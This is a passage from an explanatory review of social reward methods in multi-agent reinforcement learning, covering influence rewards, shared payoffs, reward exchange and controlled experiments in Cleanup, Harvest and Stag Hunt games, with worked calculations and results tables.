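2. It replaces the leader's action with others the leader could have taken, called counterfactual actions, and records the follower's probabilities for each. Everything else the follower sees and remembers stays the same.
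3. It averages these distributions, weighting each by how likely the leader was to take that action. The average, called the marginal distribution, describes a follower that doesn't know what the leader did.
4. It measures how far the distribution in step 1 is from the average in step 3.

The usual measure for step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)), which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The influence c is the sum of the divergences for all followers. The leader trains on αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game and α and β are weights.

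For example, suppose the follower is at the river in Cleanup and can't see the apple field. As far as it can tell, the leader walks towards the field 20 per cent of the time and stands still otherwise. The follower heads for the field with probability 0.9 if the leader walks and 0.1 if the leader stands still. On average, it heads for the field with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. When the leader walks, its influence is

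0.9 ln(0.9/0.26) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.74) = 0.92,

and when it stands still, its influence is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.26) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.74) = 0.08.

Walking earns more because the leader does it less often, so it moves the follower further from the follower's average behaviour. If the leader walked half the time, either action would earn 0.37. If it always walked, the follower's average would be 0.9 and the influence would be 0. An agent that always does the same thing therefore gets no influence reward, however much the others depend on it. For example, a full-time cleaner could get none even while keeping the whole group fed.

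The leader's average influence in the example is 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.25. This equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Jaques and colleagues proved that the expected influence reward always equals the mutual information. They reward each action separately because an agent can then learn more easily which of its actions had an effect. They got similar results with other measures of the distance between distributions.

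### Influence through visible actions

In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues divided each group of five into influencers and agents they could influence. The influencers acted first, and the program read the other agents' probabilities directly from their networks. The researchers tuned the number of influencers, settling on one in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

The influenced agents could see the influencers' actions even when the influencers were out of view, and ordinary A3C agents couldn't. Jaques and colleagues therefore also trained groups with this information but no influence reward. Seeing others' actions raised collective return somewhat, but adding the reward eventually raised it significantly further in both games, so the extra information doesn't explain the whole gain.

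The two groups still differed in more than the reward, because Jaques and colleagues tuned each one separately. In Cleanup, the best setting without the reward had three agents in the influencers' position. The best setting with the reward had one, and the influenced agents also received a reward for being influenced, so they had a reason to respond to the influencer even when responding brought them no apples.

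Recordings from a high-scoring Cleanup group suggest how influence helped. The influencer walked only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so an agent that couldn't see the field could tell whether apples had grown. Agents needed this information to choose between cleaning and eating. In one recorded moment, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer from the influencer standing still that no apples had appeared yet.

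### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, each agent also sent a symbol to all the others on every step, choosing from nine symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The network had two outputs, one for moving around the game and one for choosing the symbol. The influence reward applied only to the choice of symbol. Jaques and colleagues trained each agent's movements on that agent's game reward alone.

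This design comes closer to premise 3 than the others. An agent got no social reward for cleaning the river or leaving an apple on the tree, so any benefit had to come from apples. Yet the agents with influential messages finished at 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for selfish A3C agents. They also learned faster than a comparison group that had the same two outputs but trained its messages on game rewards, and their return was significantly higher than that group's for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message output no game reward.

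However, the two outputs shared most of the network, so training the messages also changed the features the agents used to decide how to move. Informative messages can also change how others behave, and therefore which action has the highest payoff, even though the payoffs for moving were the same.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages has to be helpful, because listeners can ignore messages and learn to heed them only if doing so brings them reward. They found that influence was above its average on fewer than 10 per cent of steps, which suggests that listeners responded selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were more open to influence also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But better-trained agents might both respond to messages and collect more apples, without one causing the other.

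A message that helps its listener may still hurt the group. In Harvest, a listener that follows a symbol to the last apple in a patch receives a reward of 1, but the patch then stops regrowing, so everyone loses its future apples. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents meet repeatedly, so an agent that sends unreliable messages loses its influence. Agents that meet only once would not lose influence this way.

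### Influence with a model of other agents

The first experiment relied on access to the other agents' networks. For the third, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent its own model that learned to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view. An agent could then estimate its influence by using the model to predict what the others would have done if it had acted differently. Because influence was now measured on the others' actions at the next step, every agent could influence every other.

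Learning to predict other agents may be useful in itself, since it can train the network to represent where they are and what they are doing. The control agents therefore trained the same kind of model but received no influence reward. They did better than ordinary A3C agents but worse than the influence agents.

In Cleanup, the two groups had the same learning rates and the same setting for random exploration, so they were more alike than the groups in the first experiment. But tuning gave the prediction task about 11 times as much weight in the influence agents as in the control agents (15.0 against 1.3), and about 6 times as much in Harvest. Part of the difference in results might therefore come from better prediction. To rule this out, a researcher would have to train the control agents with the heavier weight as well.

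Jaques and colleagues also gave the influence reward only when the other agent was in view, because predictions about distant agents are less accurate. They acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together. An agent might then collect more apples because it stays near others, regardless of how much it influences them.

### Final returns

The table gives the final collective returns that Jaques and colleagues report. They took the figures for inequity aversion from Hughes and colleagues.

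| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions had higher returns than the selfish agents in both games. The agents with a model of others had the highest return in Cleanup but the lowest of the three in Harvest, where they did much worse than inequity aversion. The other two versions did worse than inequity aversion in Cleanup and better in Harvest. The Harvest figures leave out runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples.

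The best weight on the influence reward also differed between the games. With a model of others, it was 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. With messages, it was 2.75 in Cleanup and 4.83 in Harvest. Because the weight was tuned separately for each game, these results don't show how well one fixed reward would work in both.

Agents rewarded for influence don't appear to learn faster than inequity-averse agents. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares the published Cleanup curves. Inequity-averse agents reached a score of about 250 by 160 million steps, while basic influence agents needed 300 million to reach 200. Phasing in the influence reward gradually may explain some of the gap, and the two curves come from separate studies with separate tuning.

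### Does influence pay agents to cooperate?

A shared payoff rewards an agent that cleans for the apples that others eat. The influence reward has no such term, so if it makes agents clean more, the obvious explanations are that they coordinate better or try more useful things. Jaques and colleagues also suggest that each agent's learning signal is less noisy when agents' actions depend on one another in a predictable way.

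But an influence reward can still accidentally offset what an agent loses by helping others. In the toy version of Cleanup, where cleaning makes 3 apples grow, a selfish agent loses 0.4 by cleaning. With an influence weight of 0.62, it would break even if cleaning earned it 0.4/0.62 = 0.65 more influence than not cleaning. That could happen if its choice strongly affected where even one other agent went. Its best reply would then change, even though it receives no reward for the others' apples.

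Jaques and colleagues demonstrated this kind of change in a small game called Box Trapped. One agent is shut in a box, and the other can let it out or eat apples, which never run out. Trained selfish agents never opened the box. Slow learning doesn't explain this, because opening the box earned them no reward. The influence reward gave agents a reason to open it, since a free agent can respond to what others do. Agents with that reward opened the box in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps.

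Influence happened to help in that game because the most influential thing an agent could do was free the other one. Suppose the leader in the earlier example fires its fining beam instead of walking towards the field, and the follower responds by fleeing with the same probabilities. The leader's influence is again 0.92. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the reward applies whether or not the influence benefits either agent. Jaques and colleagues caution that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on the balance between the two rewards.

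In some games, players use influence against each other. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes an influence reward for Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden "wolves". Players on the good side earn the reward when others follow them in voting out a wolf, and wolves earn it when good players start to suspect one another. The researcher has to specify the direction of influence for each side, which the original reward leaves open.

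### Later tests

Other researchers have had much less success with the influence reward. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) tested it on groups of five PPO agents in Cleanup and Harvest, tuning each method separately. Every agent had a model of the others and received the reward. In Cleanup, the influence agents did only marginally better than selfish ones, and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for reaching observations it failed to predict.

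The curiosity agents' reward has no social content, so if they do as well as influence agents, the influence reward may help mainly by making agents explore. The curiosity agents also reached their best performance sooner, after 348,000 steps compared with 726,000 for the influence agents. But both gains over selfish learning were small, so this is weak evidence about why influence worked in the original experiments. Agents whose reward depended on what others earned did better than either. This is consistent with selfish agents lacking an incentive to cooperate, but the better-performing agents also had information about others' rewards that the influence agents lacked.

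In Harvest, Xiang and colleagues found little difference between influence, curiosity and selfish learning. But they trained for at most a million steps, while the original influence curves in Cleanup extend to about 300 million. Their results therefore count against a quick benefit from influence, but leave open whether it would have outperformed the other two with more training.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, also used influence agents as a comparison, with five seeds. The influence reward hardly improved collective return in Coins or in a small, four-agent version of Cleanup. Agents in this Cleanup have no cleaning beam and must walk onto the waste to remove it, so they give up more to clean. Groups trained on their total reward did well in both games, which shows that agents could learn a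 cooperative solution, but the influence reward didn't lead them to it.

In the Utrecht University master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) tried to reduce the amount of training by combining influence-style rewards with curiosity. Heemskerk tested these rewards using PPO in Cleanup and Harvest and found no conclusive evidence that they made a significant difference. PPO also failed to learn Harvest successfully with or without them.

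Heemskerk didn't tune the settings and limits both findings to untuned settings. The original study searched for the best settings for each game, so the two results are compatible. Mohamed and colleagues later got PPO agents to harvest far more than selfish ones by tuning a different social reward, so the algorithm alone probably wasn't the obstacle. But Heemskerk's result does challenge the idea that selfish learners need only a small push to cooperate. If they did, we might expect an untuned bonus to help at least sometimes.

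Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques first developed the open-source version of the two games, which Heemskerk also worked on. The documentation in timf34's copy of *Sequential Social Dilemma Games* includes learning curves only for untuned PPO and lists A3C, the algorithm used for the original results, as untested. These later tests show that the published gains depend on more than adding the reward. The gains may still be correct, because none of the tests repeats the original experiment with the same algorithm, tuning and training budget.

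### Adding a direction to influence

Several later papers try to make influence more useful by changing what counts as influence worth rewarding. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards an agent both for influencing its partner's actions and for being influenced by them, and the reward grows with the strength of influence in both directions. Jaques and colleagues had used a similar reward for being influenced in their best Cleanup setting, but only in the first experiment.

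*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses empowerment, an agent's control over its own future states, instead of influence over others. A researcher can have an agent maximise its own empowerment or another agent's, which makes the choice between selfish and altruistic behaviour explicit.

*PIMAEX* (2025) keeps the influence reward and adds a term that multiplies an agent's influence on another by the reward the other receives. One of its measures of influence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the leader made the follower's action. In the earlier example, the leader walks and the follower heads for the field, so the influence is ln(0.9/0.26) = 1.24. If the follower then eats an apple, the leader's new term is 1.24. If the follower is fined 50, the term is −62. The influence reward would be positive in both cases.

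The new term gives agents a reason to influence others for the better, but it also makes each agent's reward depend on others' rewards again. A higher return could therefore come from a new incentive to help, as with shared payoffs. *PIMAEX* adds another term for the long-term value of influence and can include novelty in another agent's reward, so that agents lead one another to unfamiliar states.

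## Shared payoffs

The most direct social reward gives an agent part of what the other agents earn. In the toy version of Cleanup, this made cleaning worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise lose reward by doing it. A shared payoff can also help agents learn to cooperate in games where cooperating was already worthwhile.

### Four ways to share

With a common reward, every agent trains on the sum of all the agents' game rewards. Researchers can share less by choosing a weight w, so that agent i trains on

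rᵢ + w · Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. A weight of 0 gives a selfish learner and a weight of 1 gives the common reward.

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. Some people maximise their own share. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), others maximise the group's total, other people's benefit or their own lead. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this preference into a target angle θ\*. If r̄ is the average reward of the other agents, the observed angle is θ = arctan(r̄/rᵢ), and the agent trains on

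rᵢ − κ · |θ\* − θ|,

where κ sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. An agent with a target of 0° prefers to have everything itself, one with 45° prefers an equal split, and one with 90° prefers the others to have everything. If an agent has 1 and the others average 3, the angle is about 72°, which misses a target of 45° by 27° and a target of 90° by 18°.

The angle depends only on the proportions between rewards. It is 45° whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100, so an agent with a target of 45° gets no social reward for increasing the group's total.

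In reward exchange, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) developed, each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then trains on

s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ.

If each agent keeps a share s = 1/n of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, everyone trains on the group's average, which is a scaled-down version of the common reward. Sharing creates no new reward, unlike adding a weight w on others' rewards, so self-interested agents could in principle agree by contract to share. Keeping a share s has the same effect on the best policy as a weight of w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). In the five-agent toy game, cleaning was worthwhile once w exceeded 1/6, so it would be worthwhile if each agent kept less than 60 per cent of its reward.

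### Stag hunts

In a Stag Hunt, cooperation is already an equilibrium. Suppose two players get 2 each if both hunt, a player who forages always gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets −2. A selfish player gains 1 by hunting if its partner hunts and loses 3 if its partner forages, so hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts with probability above 3/4. Early in training, a partner that acts at random hunts less often than that, so both learners drift towards foraging.

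In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave an agent a reward of (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. With α = 0.5, both mismatched outcomes are worth (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. Compared with not hunting, hunting now gains 2.5 if the partner hunts and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, so the probability of the partner hunting that makes hunting worthwhile falls from 3/4 to 3/8. They proved that raising either player's α enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting, which is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it.

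In the simple matrix game, giving the prosocial reward to only one agent in each pair worked almost as well as giving it to both. The other agent trained on its own payoff throughout and still learned to hunt, so it had the capacity and incentive to cooperate and had lacked only a partner that hunted often enough.

Prosocial rewards were less reliable with five players. When one central agent played with four others who didn't play with one another, the group was much more likely to hunt if the central agent was prosocial. When everyone played with everyone, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a "weak-link" game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. Groups coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was high. Cleanup poses a similar problem when apples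 grow only if several agents clean.

Exploration limited the benefit too. In a version on a 5 by 5 grid, the stag moved towards the nearest agent, so an agent exploring at random usually met it alone. A single prosocial agent then learned to avoid the stag as well. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away instead, the agents almost never reached it together, so the shared payoff could rarely reinforce hunting and they never learned to hunt.

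### One network, two rewards

Cleanup differs from the Stag Hunt because an agent can gain by leaving the work to others. In the ICLR 2026 version of *SocialJax* (Guo et al.), agents with a common reward cleaned about 110 river tiles, while selfish agents cleaned about 9. Both groups had the same network design, training settings, view and training budget, and a single switch in the program determined which reward they received. Premise 1 of the inference, that the learners differ only in their reward, therefore holds unusually well here, although the listed settings specify only one seed.

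This result settles whether that network has enough representational capacity, but not whether the trained selfish agents already knew how to clean. Guo and colleagues also found essentially the same learning curves whether the agents shared one network or had separate ones.

Guo and colleagues also trained agents with different target angles. The table gives their returns in four games.

| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
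|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0.02 | 0.06 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Harvest, open map | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |

The jump in Cleanup looks like an incentive threshold, which the formula suggests should lie above 45°. An agent that eats while the others get nothing has an angle of 0° and misses its target by θ\*. An agent that gets nothing while the others eat has an angle of 90° and misses by 90° − θ\*. The second miss is smaller only if θ\* is above 45°, so only then does the social term favour going without over eating alone. Giving up apples also lowers the agent's own reward, which pushes the threshold higher. In both Cleanup and Harvest, returns rise sharply between 45° and 67.5°. A target of 45° is enough in Coins, where an agent can cooperate by leaving the other player's coins alone while still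 collecting its own.

McKee and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Cleanup with A2C. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. Collective return was −10 at a target of 0°, 1 at 45° and 564 at 90°.

However, the same jump could appear if sharing only made cleaning easier to learn. In the *SocialJax* version of Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. A reward that gradually made each agent more likely to keep cleaning might have no visible effect until three cleaned together, and then the return would rise sharply. To separate the two explanations, we need to know what selfish agents do once they have learned to clean. Both studies also chose κ for agents with a target of 90° and kept it for the other angles, so agents with lower targets might have done better with a different penalty.

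### How much sharing is enough

The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest fraction of their rewards that agents can keep while reward exchange still makes cooperation the better choice whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues calculated it for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0.

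- If the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 4s, so cooperating is better if s < 3/4.
- If the partner defects, cooperating yields 4(1 − s) and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is again better if s < 3/4.

So s\* is 3/4. In the textbook versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt, it is 2/3. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves s\* unchanged.

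The self-interest level usually falls as groups grow. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 for itself, while a cooperator gives 3 to the other player. If there are n players and the 3 is divided equally among the others, cooperating is better when 3(1 − s)/(n − 1) > s, which means s < 3/(n + 2). The level is 3/5 with three players and 1/3 with seven. Agents can keep more of their reward if they share it only with those who affect them. When each of three players can help just one other, Willis and colleagues showed that each needs to give only a quarter of its reward to the player whose cooperation benefits it.

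Nobody can list every policy in Cleanup or Harvest, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated s\* by training:

1. They tuned PPO on a one-player version of each game. For Cleanup, they limited pollution so that any cleaning made some apples grow, and kept the best resulting policy as a starting point.
2. They added selfish players one at a time until there were seven, training for 18 million steps at each stage.
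3. They lowered s in stages, again training for 18 million steps at each.
4. They chose the largest s at which collective return was not significantly below the best return they measured.

Starting with selfish groups made the test harder. If agents abandoned a selfish outcome once they shared enough, that outcome was probably no longer stable. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of collective return across five seeds.

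| Fraction kept, s | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

The estimated s\* is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps 0.25 of its reward values its own apple twice as much as another agent's. The lower values of s came later in training, so part of the improvement could come from extra experience.

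A second experiment makes this less likely. Willis and colleagues put copies of the one-player policies directly into groups of seven and trained them at a fixed s. Groups that kept all their rewards didn't reach a cooperative outcome in either game, while groups at s\* did. Groups that kept slightly more than s\* also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. So the fraction shared affected both the speed and the outcome of learning, and agents could learn to cooperate even when cooperation was not their best choice against every possible partner.

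#### Selfish agents that know how

Agents entering the selfish stages of training in Harvest had already learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but in groups of five to seven, further training on individual rewards undid this. The agents stripped the patches and returns collapsed, probably because each agent gets the whole apple it picks, while the lost regrowth is spread over more players. This points to a missing incentive, so it counts against premise 3, that a social reward adds only a signal or a bias.

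The result in Cleanup was different. In a recording of seven selfish agents, three cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. After reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and ate nothing, so the exchange had changed its incentive. However, the selfish agents had also cleaned, though later and less.

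The selfish learners in *SocialJax* started from scratch and barely cleaned. Although the rules of the two versions differ, the contrast suggests that the jump in Cleanup from 0.02 to 1,411 reflects both a learning problem and an incentive problem. Selfish agents may never discover how to keep apples growing, and once they know how, they clean less than would be best for the group.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, learning was the main obstacle. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, and green ones, worth 2 divided among everyone. Each kind regrows when agents eat it, so an agent that eats green mushrooms benefits later when others eat the new ones. Willis and colleagues found that selfish agents generally did better with policies that ate more of the mushrooms that benefit the group. Yet PPO agents that trained in a full group from the start ate red mushrooms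 almost exclusively. When training began with one player and added the others gradually, selfish agents learned to eat green ones without any social reward, and reward exchange brought no further gain.

In the *SocialJax* version of Mushrooms, however, returns rise steeply with the target angle. The two results don't conflict, because that version has different regrowth rules and Guo and colleagues did find a dilemma in it. But a researcher couldn't tell from the rising returns alone whether sharing had supplied an incentive or just made up for a poor start.

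### The cost of sharing everything

A common reward removes the conflict between agents but makes it harder for each to learn what it contributed. One result is the lazy-agent problem, in which an agent learns to do little because it gets the group's reward anyway.

Sharing also adds noise. Suppose an action affects only the reward of the agent that takes it, and the rewards of all seven agents vary independently with equal variance. The sum then has seven times the variance of one agent's reward, so the agent needs about seven times as many samples to measure the action's effect with the same precision. For this reason, Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosocial rewards may slow learning where agents only weakly affect one another. Cleaning, by contrast, mainly benefits others, so the common reward contains a signal that the cleaner's own reward lacks.

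Even agents with identical interests may coordinate badly. By the end of Willis and colleagues' Harvest experiments, seven agents were training on what was effectively a common reward, yet together they collected less than one agent could alone. Each would have received more if six had stayed in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) saw a similar failure in Cleanup. They trained six PPO agents in three teams of two and varied how much weight each agent gave to its own reward, its team's and the whole group's. When the agents put full weight on the group's reward, four typically cleaned and two picked apples. The cleaners received so much shared reward that they didn't learn to pick. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the group's, two cleaned and four picked, and the mean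 reward rose from 230 to 306.

The agents that earned 230 were trained only on the group's reward, so lack of concern for the group can't explain the lower figure. A little self-interest helped agents find a better division of labour. Agents that gave 0.8 to their team and 0.2 to themselves did almost as well, at 299, without sharing anything with the other teams. Guo and colleagues report in *SocialJax* that reward exchange also did substantially better than the common reward in Cleanup. It did substantially worse in Gift Refinement, where tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away, so partial sharing isn't always better.

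Mixed populations can also outperform uniformly altruistic ones. In the Cleanup experiments of McKee and colleagues, populations with varied target angles averaging 75° had a mean return of 1,939, more than three times the return of populations in which every agent's target was 90°. In the uniform populations, some agents did the prosocial work regardless of who else was in the group, and a small proportion of agents received most of the rewards. In their version of Harvest, however, the uniformly altruistic populations had the highest returns.

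Some agents may earn nothing even when the collective return is high, as the poorest benevolent agents did in Mohamed and colleagues' work. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a weight times the sum of the other agents' rewards. They tested weights from 0 to 2, and 0.85 gave the highest collective return in both Cleanup and Harvest. But in every Cleanup solution with a collective return above 20, at least one agent did not earn a positive return.

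The weight on other agents' rewards helps explain why an agent might keep cleaning. If it leaves the river to eat an apple that another agent would have eaten, it gains 1 but loses 0.85, and the net gain of 0.15 may not justify the walk. An agent that earns nothing could therefore be doing essential work or sitting idle, and we can't tell which from its own return.

Agents can also be so generous that they underuse the resources they preserve. In the open version of Harvest, agents with a target of 90° had lower returns than agents with a common reward, even though they left more apples on the map (38 compared with 24). Guo and colleagues attribute this to agents avoiding apples so that others could have them.

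### Learning how much to share

The best amount of sharing varies between games, and a researcher may need many training runs to find it. Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, let agents adjust it themselves. Each of six Cleanup agents had one policy for playing and a second that could change, every 96 episodes, how the agent divided its reward between itself, its team and the whole group. The agents began by sharing everything. Over 340 million steps, they earned 34.2 per cent more than agents that kept sharing everything. Agents that always shared only within their team earned slightly more than those that could adjust, but their rewards were less equal.

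Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents from scratch using the sharing weights the earlier agents had learned, which differed from agent to agent. The new group had the highest mean reward of any they tested and was much more equal than the team-sharing group. Its curve does not include the 340 million steps the earlier agents took to find the weights.

### When rewards change scale

A social reward of a fixed size can stop working if the game's rewards grow. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 0, mutual cooperators get −1 each, mutual defectors get −2 each and a lone cooperator gets −3. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1, so a fine of 1.5 deters it. If all the payoffs double, defecting gains 2 and the same fine no longer works, even though the game is strategically the same. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* points out that normalising the rewards,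 a common way to stabilise training, doesn't restore the balance between the fine and the payoffs.

Reward exchange avoids this problem because the shared part scales with the rest of the reward. Target angles only partly avoid it. If all rewards become ten times as large, the angle stays the same, but if κ is unchanged, the penalty for missing the target is only a tenth as large relative to the rewards from apples.

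*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* proposes DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange differences between their rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends a request to its partner, and the partner replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the requester's current reward. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the exchange swaps their payoffs. In one example, the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. The differences scale with the payoffs, so this remains true if the payoffs double.

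In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with constant payoffs, agents sustained cooperation under DRIVE and two earlier methods, one with fixed payments and one with learned payments. When the payoffs grew steadily, DRIVE agents kept cooperating, but cooperation declined under the earlier methods. The incentive to cooperate under those methods had weakened during training, so a researcher who tested them only on growing payoffs might wrongly conclude that the agents learned cooperation poorly.

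Under equal reward exchange, each agent's share of any one partner's reward shrinks as the group grows. With DRIVE, a defector's penalty depends only on the neighbour it has exploited most, so *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* argues that adding agents doesn't dilute the penalty. However, the method requires agents to follow the exchange protocol and report their rewards truthfully.

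## Controls that separate the explanations

Inequity aversion, influence rewards and shared payoffs usually change both an agent's incentives and its learning signal, so a higher curve doesn't show which change mattered. A better test changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. Researchers have done this by varying network size, task difficulty or the agents' information, or by removing an added reward, though mostly in games simpler than Cleanup and Harvest.

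### Network size

Leibo and colleagues compared selfish learners with smaller and larger networks in a pair of two-player games. In Gathering, players collect apples that reappear after a fixed delay. They can also fire a beam, which removes the other player for a while after two hits. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other player leaves all the apples to the one who remains, so Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often agents fired. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and every wolf near the capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone, so they measured it as 2 minus the average number of wolves at a capture.

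The agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each policy is to carry out. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but it has to track that player and aim to hit them. In Wolfpack, an agent can ignore its partner when hunting alone but has to coordinate to hunt as a pair. In each game, the larger network helped agents learn the more complicated behaviour. Both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted opposite effects.

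So more capacity need not mean more cooperation. In Harvest, a larger network might even speed up the decline, since Perolat and colleagues' agents began to strip the orchard once they became efficient pickers. A larger network might help in Cleanup, where the cooperative policy looks like the more complicated one because an agent has to find the river, aim at the waste and walk back.

Larger networks are often easier to train, so even the improvement in Wolfpack doesn't prove that the smaller network was unable to represent hunting in pairs. Suitable weights may have existed that the training algorithm didn't find. A researcher could check this by training the small network to imitate a successful pair.

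Leibo and colleagues also varied how much weight agents gave to later rewards, and the more patient agents defected more in both games. In Gathering, the benefit of removing a rival comes later, as extra apples, so a short-sighted agent has less reason to fire its beam. Undervaluing the future therefore doesn't always explain why selfish agents fail to cooperate. Storing ten times as much past experience for training made agents defect less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack.

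### Harder games with the same rewards

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) kept the rewards of a Stag Hunt fixed and changed how the agents and the stag start and move. Two PPO agents share a 5 by 5 grid with one stag and two plants. Each agent gets 25 if they reach the stag together, −1 if it reaches the stag alone, and 2 if it reaches a plant. The episode ends once both have received a reward.

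Yasir and colleagues trained five pairs of agents in each of eight versions of the game, for 4 million steps. The agents started in fixed or random places, the stag started in the centre or in a random cell, and it moved either towards the nearest agent or at random. In five versions, the agents hunted together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, their combined reward rarely exceeded 4, which is what two foragers get.

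The agents in these three versions had an incentive to hunt. If each agent chose only between hunting and foraging, hunting would have the higher expected reward whenever the partner hunted with probability above 3/26, or about 12 per cent. In practice, hunters sometimes failed to catch the stag together. When Yasir and colleagues paired trained hunters and foragers, two hunters earned between 8 and 15 each, a lone hunter less than 0.6 and a forager about 2. With those payoffs, hunting is the better choice if the partner's probability of hunting is above a threshold of 10 to 19 per cent, depending on the version.

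Three further experiments narrow down what the agents lacked:

- Yasir and colleagues had a single policy control both agents and maximise their combined reward. It did badly in the same three versions, even though it had no conflict of interest to overcome.
- They tuned the settings for separate agents and trained them for 48 million steps, 12 times as long as before. The agents still foraged.
- They made plants worthless and charged 0.5 per step for the first 2 million steps, then restored the original rewards for another 2 million. The agents learned to hunt together and kept doing so often enough to earn far more than foragers.

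The last experiment shows that the network could represent hunting and that the original rewards could sustain it. The agents had not hunted together enough to learn its value. Premise 3 describes this situation, in which an added reward supplies only a signal or a bias, although the temporary reward here was not social.

Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to the complexity of the environment, which they measure by how many of its features are random. But agents failed when only the stag's movement was random and succeeded when its starting place was random too. Perhaps a stag that starts in a random cell is sometimes close to both agents, which makes their first joint catch easier.

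*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports that starting positions matter in a gridworld Stag Hunt. PPO agents without social preferences that started near the hares learned very early in training to hunt hares alone. Agents with social preferences learned to cooperate even from there, so a social reward can make up for a poor starting position.

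A change in the learner can have a similar effect. In another gridworld Stag Hunt, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) kept the game's rewards fixed and varied the agents' risk aversion. Agents with little risk aversion settled on hunting stags, while highly risk-averse agents settled on hares. Low risk aversion looks like a helpful inductive bias, but we could equally call it a change in incentive because it changes how an agent values an uncertain reward.

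### Knowing who cleans

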